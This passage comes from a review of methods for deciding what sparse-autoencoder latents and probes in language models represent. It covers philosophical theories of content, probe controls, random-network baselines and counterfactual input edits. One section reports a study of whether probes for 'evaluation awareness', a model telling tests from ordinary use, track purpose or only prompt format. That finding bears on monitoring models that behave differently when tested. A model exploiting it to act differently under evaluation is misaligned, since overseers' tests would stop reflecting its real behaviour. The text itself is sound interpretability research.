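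Nicholas Shea's reply matters more for artificial systems. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports that Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Functions can therefore come from learning or design, without evolution.

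Training is a plausible source of such functions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, which measures the network's errors during training. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so the final weights are there partly because they helped lower it. But training involves only one network and no offspring, so it counts as selection only in a loose sense. Philosophers who accept learning as a source of functions already use a similarly loose notion of selection.

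Even if training supplies functions, they are functions for predicting text, at least in the first and longest phase of a language model's training, and they don't settle what to call a latent that fires on the word "wait". Suppose that in the training data "wait" often came just before a writer corrected a mistake, and that the network's response to the word helped it predict the correction. Neander's and Millikan's theories would then favour different labels, neither of them "reasoning". Neander's would favour "wait", because the network responds to that word. Millikan's would favour something like "a correction is coming", because the response lowered the loss only when a correction followed.

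Assigning a function to an SAE latent is harder still, because the original network never computes the latent. Any function that came from predicting text belongs to a pattern in the network's activations, which the latent may match only roughly.

History is also hard to use as evidence. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained network, the copy would be a Swampman, but every experiment on it would give the same results as on the original. To establish what training favoured, researchers would need records of it, such as copies of the network saved at different stages. Most interpretability experiments use only the finished network, so researchers need criteria they can apply to that network alone.

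### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023) offers such criteria in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A network's activations represent a property of its inputs, for a given task, if they carry information about the property, the network uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding defines each criterion by an experiment. Let $h$ be the activation on some input, $Z$ the property, and $g_Z$ a probe that turns $h$ into a probability for each possible value of $Z$.

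**Information.** The activations carry information about $Z$ if researchers can train a successful probe, which is one whose average error on new inputs is below some threshold. The error in question is cross-entropy, which is high when the probe gave the correct answer a low probability. The justification comes from the definition of mutual information:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ measures the uncertainty about $Z$ before the activation $h$ is known, and $H(Z \mid h)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterward. The probe's expected error can't be smaller than $H(Z \mid h)$, so a small error guarantees that $h$ removes much of the uncertainty. Removing much of the uncertainty is a much weaker condition than Dretske's, which requires a probability of 1.

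**Use.** To find out whether the network uses this information, a researcher applies an edit $a$ that makes the activation less informative about $Z$ and leaves it otherwise unchanged, then checks whether the output gets worse. The edit must meet two conditions:

$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big) \quad \text{for every plausible probe } g_Z$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0 \quad \text{for every plausible probe } g_Y \text{ of any other property } Y$$

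The first condition, ablate, requires the predictions of every plausible probe for $Z$ to become less certain. The second, control, requires the predictions of probes for every other property to stay nearly the same. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is zero when they are identical.

Harding refers to "every plausible probe" because nobody knows how the network's later layers read the activation, and the probes stand in for the ways they might do so. A probe can succeed without being plausible. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the state of the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe could have extracted the list of moves, learned the rules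 and computed the board state, even if the network never computed it. Harding therefore restricts the probes to ones about as complex as the later layers, and excludes those that could succeed by memorising their training examples.

**Misrepresentation.** In Harding's example, suppose BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the hypothesis is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher edits the activation so that the output of every plausible part-of-speech probe moves closer to the correct label, "noun", while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If BERT had no representation of the word's part of speech, the edit would have nothing to correct,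 so misrepresentation is different from a lack of representation.

The criterion also bears on the disjunction problem. Suppose that a fox triggers a network's "dog" state. This counts as an error if replacing "dog" with "not a dog" would improve the output. It would in a program that counts dogs, but perhaps not in one that warns of any animal on the road. The researcher's choice of task therefore sets the standard of success, which in teleosemantics is set by the history of selection.

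### One edit, two properties

Another of Harding's examples shows that most of the difficulty lies in the control condition. BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". One hypothesis is that it represents the number of each noun (singular for "man", plural for "children") and the sentence's grammatical structure, or parse. Suppose a researcher tests whether BERT uses number by applying an edit that makes a number probe less certain, and the two verb forms become about equally likely, as they should if BERT uses this information.

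Suppose also that the researcher has a probe for the parse, which estimates the probability that "man" is the subject of the missing verb. With invented figures, the readings might be these:

| Probe | Before the edit | After the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number: "man" is singular | 95% | 60% | Entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits |
| Parse: "man" is the subject | 90% | 20% | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 1.65 bits |

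The edit meets the ablate condition for this number probe but clearly violates the control condition for the parse. A network that no longer identified the subject might also assign "waves" and "wave" equal probability, because the sentence contains one singular noun and one plural noun, so the result doesn't show that BERT uses number. The edit is fat-handed, in the sense introduced earlier. A better edit would lower the number probe's certainty and leave the parse probe near 90%. If the preference for "waves" still disappeared, the disturbed parse could not explain it.

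Harding points out that the problem can arise even when number and parse are uncorrelated in the training text. Two uncorrelated properties can share an activation, and an edit aimed at one can still disturb the other, so using more varied sentences wouldn't fix the problem.

No one can train probes for every other property, so an experiment can only approximate the control condition. Harding suggests controlling for any property that appears in a plausible rival explanation, and including more properties when in doubt, since extra probes are easy to train. Researchers can also choose the smallest edit that works and check whether it disturbs the other probes more than random edits of the same size do. Small edits can be enough because the ablate condition requires only that the probes become less certain.

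Harding uses the two conditions to assess an existing technique, Iterative Null Space Projection. It trains a linear probe for a property, deletes whatever the probe relied on from the activations, and repeats this with new probes until linear probes fail. This exceeds what the ablate condition requires for linear probes but falls short for other probes, since a non-linear probe could still recover the property. The technique also does nothing to keep other properties fixed, and it almost inevitably changes them when the properties' directions overlap.

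Sometimes no edit will separate $Z$ from $Y$. Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which of them the network represents. This is the right conclusion, but it limits how far the criteria can support a label such as "reasoning". If every text with reasoning in the researcher's collection contains "wait", and no other text does, then a probe for reasoning and a probe for the word are trained on identical labels. The two probes are therefore the same, and the control condition can't distinguish them.

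### Must a representation be able to go wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with most of this but drops the misrepresentation condition. On Yetman's account, a system's internal state represents a feature of the world or of the input if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is "robust" if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman takes these conditions to be sufficient together and leaves open whether they are necessary.

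Yetman argues against the misrepresentation criterion using the example of a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who uses only highways does as well with this map as with a perfect one, while someone who holds a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Success and failure therefore depend on how the system uses the representation as well as on how accurate it is.

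The highway map is a good counterexample to Harding's experimental definition. The map is wrong about the side streets, but correcting those errors wouldn't help the highway driver, so by that definition the map doesn't misrepresent the side streets. The example is less effective against the underlying idea that a representation must be capable of error, since the map clearly contains errors.

Dropping the criterion also creates a problem. The rabbits' neurons carry information about both dogs and dog look-alikes, and freezing is robust behaviour related to both. Yetman's conditions seem to hold for each, so the neurons would represent each. Yetman does rule out many irrelevant contents. For example, a map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but doesn't represent the ink, because the person using the map does nothing related to ink. But this reasoning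 can't rule out a rival content that is relevant to the same behaviour.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A person's map of Toronto should explain how they get between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This matters for labels on features because people expect a label such as "deception" to hold across many tasks. If a feature passes Harding's tests on one set of questions, that justifies the label only for those questions.

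### Different standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state of a language model counts as something like a belief. They look for a representation of truth, which would mark sentences as true or false and help determine the output. Other researchers had trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. This drop shows that the probes had not found a representation of truth.

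They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It gives the same verdict on paraphrases and opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, and it extends to compound sentences.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
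- **Use.** The model relies on it in producing its output, so making it less accurate generally makes the model perform worse.

Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in Harding's criteria, which concern linguistic properties such as number. A separate criterion of misrepresentation is redundant for belief, because anything that marks sentences as true or false could mark one wrongly. Use is harder to test for belief than for grammar. If an edit turns "people" from plural to singular, the model should follow it with "is" rather than "are". The effect of editing a belief is harder to predict, because an honest model and a deceptive one would say very different things, even though both would do better with true beliefs.

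A representation can be accurate and coherent yet track something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe. Sentences about which most Westerners are wrong would distinguish the two, but researchers can use only sentences whose truth or falsity they are sure of. The evidence on uniformity is discouraging so far, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marks and Tegmark built new datasets in response to the failure with negations and added interventions to test for use.

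### Why agreement between networks doesn't settle content

Agreement between networks is another possible source of evidence. If many separately trained networks organise their activations in the same way, perhaps they have all found what is really there. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that larger and more capable models have increasingly aligned representations, even when trained on different kinds of data. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality.

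Landau and Keren object that alignment doesn't establish what any of the representations are about. Researchers measure how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, and count two networks as aligned if the same pairs are similar in both. This comparison doesn't determine which property of the inputs makes their activations similar, so the disjunction problem applies to two networks just as it does to one. Suppose two networks process texts in which reasoning and the word "wait" always occur together. The measure could show perfect alignment if both networks tracked the reasoning, if both tracked the word, or if one tracked the reasoning and the other tracked the word.

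Some of the reported agreement may also be accidental. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of possible spurious correlations grows as models get larger. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the alignment effects disappeared, but some more local similarities remained. Landau and Keren recommend studying what a representation does in a particular task and which later parts of the network use it.

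### What each theory requires of an experiment

Applied to a network, the theories call for different evidence that a feature represents a concept $Z$:

| Theory | Test of the feature |
|---|---|
| Dretske's theory of information | Check that it never fires without $Z$, and that this is no coincidence of the inputs chosen |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Break its response to $Z$, then its response to each other trigger, and see which responses survive |
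| Rupert's Best Test Theory | Compare how often it fires on each natural kind the network has encountered |
| Dretske's later theory | Show that training shaped it both to indicate $Z$ and to affect the output |
| Millikan's consumers | Find what had to be true of the training examples on which its use lowered the loss |
| Neander's response functions | Find which property it responds to, and whether training favoured that response |
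| Shea's stabilised success | Show that learning gave it a stable role in the network's successes |
| Harding's criteria | Train probes for $Z$, make them less certain and then correct them, with other probes held still, and measure the output |
| Yetman's conditions | Change it and see whether behaviour related to $Z$ changes to match, across many tasks |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, where $Z$ is truth | Test it on negations, paraphrases and new subjects, then reverse it and measure performance |

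## What observing activations can show

Most labels start from observation. A researcher runs a network on a collection of texts and looks for patterns in the activations, without changing the texts or the network. The result may be a list of the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, a probe's score, or a latent's place in a ranking.

### Top-activating examples

The simplest way to label a latent is to read the texts that activate it most. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually show these texts to a language model and ask it for a description. They score the description by how well it predicts where the latent fires. In a test called fuzzing, they give a language model the description and texts with some tokens marked, and it has to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

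A good score shows that the description fits the latent, but not that the latent reflects anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. The random copies predict text very poorly, yet for the largest model, descriptions of their latents scored about as well as descriptions of the trained model's latents. Smaller models showed more of a gap. Scores fell to near chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, so that a word no longer affected the activations consistently.

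A plausible explanation is that a random network's activations still carry information about the current token. Latents from the random copies tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, and descriptions such as "fires on the word 'wait'" are easy to get right. In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, but the fuzzing score doesn't measure that difference.

The choice of texts also matters. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* recounts a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that some neurons in BERT seemed to have clear meanings only because researchers had run the model on one particular dataset. Dretske raised the same worry with his example of a region where every sphere happens to be plastic.

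One remedy is to use random networks as a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same interpretability method on $B$ randomised networks and counting how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks scoring at least as well}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Shuffling the labels instead can make the test too easy to pass. This happened in *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations. Its concepts vary smoothly over space and time, as do many of the functions an untrained network computes. Shuffling a concept's values destroys this smoothness, so every concept passed the shuffling test easily, whether or not training had anything to do with it.

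### What a high probe score shows

Researchers had similar doubts about probes before SAEs became popular. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high accuracy reflects the activations or just what the probe learned in training. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

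| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer memorised almost the whole random assignment, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech. The linear probe also memorised much of the assignment, but its score is better evidence. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word itself is easier to read from the first layer.

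Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more basic objection. A network computes its activations from the sentence by a fixed rule, so the activations can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. They also contain no less, provided that no two sentences produce the same activations, because one could then in principle work out the sentence from them. With $T$ the property of interest, $S$ the sentence and $h(S)$ its activations,

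$$I(T; S) \;\ge\; I(T; h(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T; h^{-1}(h(S))\big) = I(T; S)$$

so all of these quantities are equal. A perfect probe's score would therefore be a fact about English, not about the network. If reasoning is detectable in a text at all, some probe can detect it in the activations, and the same goes for a random network that keeps sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that there is no real difference between a probe that finds structure and one that learns the task, so researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe they can.

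They also criticised control tasks for giving each word a single tag. Real tagging depends on context because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. And they saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe rather than the activations. A random tag depends only on the word, so activations that make the word easy to identify also make its tag easier to learn.

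The argument about information is valid, but it ignores how hard the information is to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare an encrypted document with the original. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but without the key only the original is of much use. They therefore count only the information that a probe from some chosen family $\mathcal V$, such as the linear probes, can extract:

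$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid h)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid h)$ is the uncertainty about $T$ that remains when the best probe in the family predicts it from $h$. On this account, a high score for a linear probe shows that the network has put the property in a form that a linear function could extract, but it doesn't show that any later layer extracts it that way.

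Hewitt and colleagues also found a way to discount what a simple cue already explains. They train one probe on a baseline and the activations, train another on the baseline alone, and subtract the second score from the first. They used each word's input-layer vector as the baseline and found that part-of-speech information persisted into much deeper layers of the language model RoBERTa than earlier comparisons had suggested. A study of reasoning could use the count of "wait" and similar words as the baseline. But this method, like Harding's control condition, can't help if those words appear in exactly the texts that contain reasoning.

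Researchers still use control tasks, but for cues other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the paper also trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

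Even a probe that passes such controls may have found something the network doesn't use. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing the directions that probes had learned from a puzzle-solving network affected its Sudoku and maze performance about as little as removing random directions did.

### Ranking latents by a contrast

To find candidate latents for a concept such as reasoning, researchers often compare two sets of texts. Ma and colleagues score latents with Cohen's $d$, a standard measure. They got consistent results when they instead ranked latents by how well their activations sorted the texts into the two sets, or by how much more often the latents fired on one set. A latent that fires on the word "wait" can still rank high on any of these measures.

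The design of SAEs may favour cues further. Ma and colleagues give a simplified mathematical argument for this. They assume that every text with reasoning adds a fixed amount to the activation along one cue direction, and a varying pattern spread over many other directions because reasoning can be phrased and organised in many ways. They also assume that the SAE has a latent for each direction, and that all the directions are at right angles to each other. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ then reduces the amount along each direction by $\lambda/2$, and sets amounts smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

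For example, suppose the cue has size 1 and the varying pattern also has a total size of about 1, spread over 100 directions, so that it typically measures about 0.1 along each. If $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. Most of the pattern's 100 amounts are below 0.2 and become zero, so the pattern keeps only about 1% of its squared size. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a fixed penalty and total size, the surviving part of the pattern shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Real SAEs don't start with a perfect set of directions. Ma and colleagues offer the argument only as motivation for their experiments, which include inserting cue words into texts that contain no reasoning.

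The number of latents also produces false leads. If an SAE has 100,000 latents and none is related to reasoning, a test that wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant latents will still flag about 1,000. Standard statistical corrections only remove coincidences, so a latent that dependably fires on "wait" will still pass the corrected test because its association with the reasoning texts is real.

### Chance agreement between networks

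Chance also affects comparisons between whole networks, such as those behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity measures tend to rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common.

One cause is width, the number of coordinates in an activation. Suppose two networks have widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, and a researcher runs both on $n$ inputs. If their activations are independent random noise, one might expect the covariances between them to be close to zero. But each is slightly off, and there are $d_x d_y$ of them. With noise of variance 1, their expected total squared size is

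$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

which grows with width. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to choose from, so the best match tends to be better by luck alone.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle one network's inputs so that they no longer correspond to the other's, and rerun the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They count only similarity above what shuffled data usually produce. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The correction reduced the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size.

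A measure of whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours held up much better, with a correlation that stayed near 0.85. Its chance level is only about 1% here, regardless of network width. So more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, though not on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks criteria for alignment, placing agreement on neighbours near the bottom and the convergence claimed in the Platonic hypothesis at the top.

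The mathematical result concerns the similarity between two networks' activations, although Landau and Keren describe it as being about spurious correlations between activations and the properties researchers look for. It therefore supports their point about content only by analogy.

### When observation leaves the effect of an edit open

Suppose two networks have the same activation, with two coordinates that are equal on every text. The first network outputs the first coordinate, and the second network outputs the second. However many texts a researcher collects, the networks will have identical outputs and identical correlations between coordinates and output. But adding 1 to the first coordinate alone raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

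The data don't even limit the possibilities to these two. For any number $t$, consider the output

$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The bracket is zero on every observed text, so $F_t$ matches the data for every value of $t$. Yet adding 1 to $x_1$ changes the output by $t$, which could be 0, 1, −50 or any other number.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, generalise this to the methods that researchers use to select latents. Let $H$ be the activations on a prompt, $F(H)$ the output, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activations. They want to know the intervention's first-order effect, or attribution:

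$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each coordinate, so $\alpha$ is the average effect the intervention would have if the output kept responding at the same rate as the change grew to full size.

Their non-identification result applies to interventions whose average change has a component in a direction along which the observed activations never vary. For such an intervention, the observations are compatible with every value of $\alpha$, positive or negative. The proof adds a term to $F$ that, like the bracket above, is zero on all the observed activations. It therefore assumes that nothing already known about the network rules out such a term. The result covers correlations, rank tests, differences between averages and probe weights, since all of these are computed only from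 the recorded activations and outputs.

In their experiments, this condition nearly always held. They analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the activations in a group varied along at most ten directions, out of thousands. Typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside those directions. This is partly because the groups were small, and a larger sample would cover more directions. Anyone with the network's weights can still calculate $\alpha$, because one backward pass per prompt gives the gradient.

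### Three ways for a probe to be wrong

A linear probe gives a prediction about an intervention if one multiplies its weight by the average change that the intervention makes to whatever the probe reads. Guo and colleagues call the result $\rho$ and prove that its difference from the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

Here $s$ is the Stein residual, $c$ the omitted-variable term and $e$ the edit-gradient covariance. They give a small example of each:

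| Source of the gap | In plain words | Example | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The trend across prompts differs from the output's sensitivity on each prompt | $H$ is −1 or 1, the output is $H^3$; add 1 to $H$ | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Other coordinates usually move along with the one the probe reads, but the edit leaves them alone | The two coordinates are equal, the output is the second; add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
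| Edit-gradient covariance | The edit is larger on prompts where the output is more (or less) sensitive | $H$ is 0 or 2, the output is $H^2/4$; set $H$ to 0 | −1/2 | −1 |

Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so the edit-gradient covariance is zero. The covariance matters for ablation, which removes more where a latent is more active and nothing where it is off. The omitted-variable term also covers edits at positions the probe doesn't read. If a probe reads only the last token of a prompt and the latent fires only on earlier tokens, the probe will predict that ablating the latent has no effect.

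### How well probes and gradients predict real edits

Guo and colleagues tested this on four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, working out who received an object in a story, and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to evaluate them. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. In a probe trained on all of a task's prompts together, most of the typical weight would have reflected differences between these groups.

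In one example, Gemma-2-9B is given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI, an existing method that scores latents by how much they help predict the output, selected 39 latents for this task. Zeroing the top-ranked latent changed the probability only to 0.353. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent changed the activations a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so removing it to suppress the answer would have had the opposite effect. The gradient closely predicted both changes in probability.

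This example doesn't show how often such cases occur, because Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required latents selected by attribution to have had a larger effect than those selected by FDFI. In the aggregate results, when they ablated latents one at a time and the output changed, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in 17–35%.

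The probe's score looks worse than a coin flip's partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as a miss. The probe read only the last position, so it predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive there. In a later analysis, the researchers gave probes the average over all positions, which removed nearly all of these predictions. The last-position limit explains only part of the poor score, because the new probes still disagreed with the attribution about the direction of the effect in 16–54% of cases, on average across tasks, and overstated its size.

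The difference matters when choosing which latents to steer. Across 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the latent each method ranked first had the largest steering effect per unit of change. When they steered each latent by as much as its highest observed activation, the top-ranked latent was correct in 16 cases for attribution, 3 for FDFI and 1 for the probe's weight. Random choice would be correct in about 3. When they steered five times as strongly, attribution was correct in only 5.

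That drop shows the limit of a first-order prediction, since the output may not keep changing at its initial rate. In the table's last example, setting $H$ to 0 changes the output by −1/2 on average, as the probe predicted, rather than by −1, because the curve flattens on the way down. The combined effect of several changes may also differ from the sum of their individual effects. On a prompt about the language of Italy, zeroing ten latents at once lowered the probability of the right answer, although the sum of their individual predictions was positive.

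More importantly for labels, a latent's effect on the output does not show what the latent represents. Suppose the gradient correctly predicts that zeroing some latent will change the probability of "Turkish". The latent might respond to Turkey, to country names in general, or to the words "people commonly speak", and the effect on this prompt could be the same in each case. Guo and colleagues claim only the effect and leave open whether a latent is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Finding out what the latent responds to would require prompts that vary the country, the topic and the wording separately.

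## Experiments that change the input

A worked solution usually contains both reasoning and words like "wait". To find out which of them a latent responds to, a researcher needs texts that contain one without the other. With one concept and one cue, there are four kinds of text:

| | "Wait" present | "Wait" absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning present | A typical worked solution, $a_{11}$ | The same solution without "wait", $a_{10}$ |
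| Reasoning absent | A recipe with "wait" added, $a_{01}$ | The recipe as written, $a_{00}$ |

Each $a$ is the latent's average activation on texts of that kind. The effect of the concept is the difference that reasoning makes, averaged over texts with and without the cue. The effect of the cue is the corresponding average for "wait":

$$E_{\text{concept}} = \tfrac12\big[(a_{11}-a_{01})+(a_{10}-a_{00})\big], \qquad E_{\text{cue}} = \tfrac12\big[(a_{11}-a_{10})+(a_{01}-a_{00})\big]$$

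The two effects add up to $a_{11}-a_{00}$, the difference researchers measure when they compare worked solutions with ordinary text, so that comparison can't separate them. The averages can also mislead. A latent that fires only when reasoning and "wait" occur together would show an equal effect of each, so it is best to look at all four numbers.

The philosophical paper *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly holds that if a system really works with contents, its operations should follow the content even when it doesn't match the statistics of text.

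### A probe for tests, or for test formats?

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, filled all four cells for a probe. The concept was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers had trained probes for it on exam questions and chat messages, but exam questions also have a recognisable format, such as a list of options. Devbunova trained one probe on this usual contrast and another on all four combinations of purpose and format, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

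| Probe trained on | Test, exam format | Test, chat format | Ordinary use, exam format | Ordinary use, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

For the first probe, the effect of the concept is about 2 percentage points and the effect of the format is about 97. For the second probe, the effect of the concept is about 96 points and the effect of the format is about 3.

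The second probe's success is less convincing than the first one's failure, because Devbunova tested the second probe on held-out prompts from the same four collections it was trained on. Each collection has its own peculiarities. The chat-format "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and a language model had rewritten all of the exam-format ordinary requests. The probe could have learned to recognise the collections without detecting anything about evaluation.

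The rewriting also unintentionally added answers to some requests, and the first probe classified only 55–70% of that set as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. Edits to a text can be fat-handed too, and the added answers had hidden part of the probe's dependence on format.

### Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of latents that seem to represent reasoning. They used six language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and contrasted ordinary web text with two collections of reasoning texts, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. They had 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning collection and ranking method, and selected about 100 candidate latents in each, mostly by effect size (Cohen's $d$).

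They then took a few of the tokens on which each candidate latent fired most strongly and inserted them into ordinary 64-token passages. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the passage, or inserting common pairs. For each latent, they kept the method with the largest effect, comparing 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

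| Configurations | Candidates with at least a small effect | Candidates with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 main ones (Gemma-3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model) | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| 2 with Llama-3.1-8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| 4 with Gemma-2 | 43–56% | 1–8% |
| 2 with other ranking methods (Gemma-3-4B) | 95–96% | 59–65% |

The abstract describes 45–90% of the candidates as "activating" after the insertion, but that range covers only the main configurations and includes small shifts. Large effects were common in the Gemma-3 models and rare in the Gemma-2 models.

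The main configuration with the fewest affected latents shows why the size of the shift matters. The insertion raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to their mean of 558 on reasoning texts. But their median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts, so a few very active latents account for much of the apparent match in the means.

Inserting tokens also tests only one of the two missing combinations, the cue without reasoning. A latent that responds to an added "wait" might still respond to reasoning that doesn't contain the word. Ma and colleagues didn't test rewordings on the latents that failed the insertion test, so their experiment shows that the cue affects those latents but doesn't rule out that reasoning does too.

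### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on 248 latents that had shown no effect of insertion, taking up to 20 from each of the main configurations. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro texts on which a latent fired strongly, and it guessed what pattern the latent detected. It then produced both kinds of text needed for the comparison: ordinary texts that contained the pattern, and reasoning texts reworded to remove the pattern but keep their meaning.

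An ordinary text counted as a counterexample if the latent's activation exceeded half its highest value on the reasoning samples. A reworded text counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that value. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

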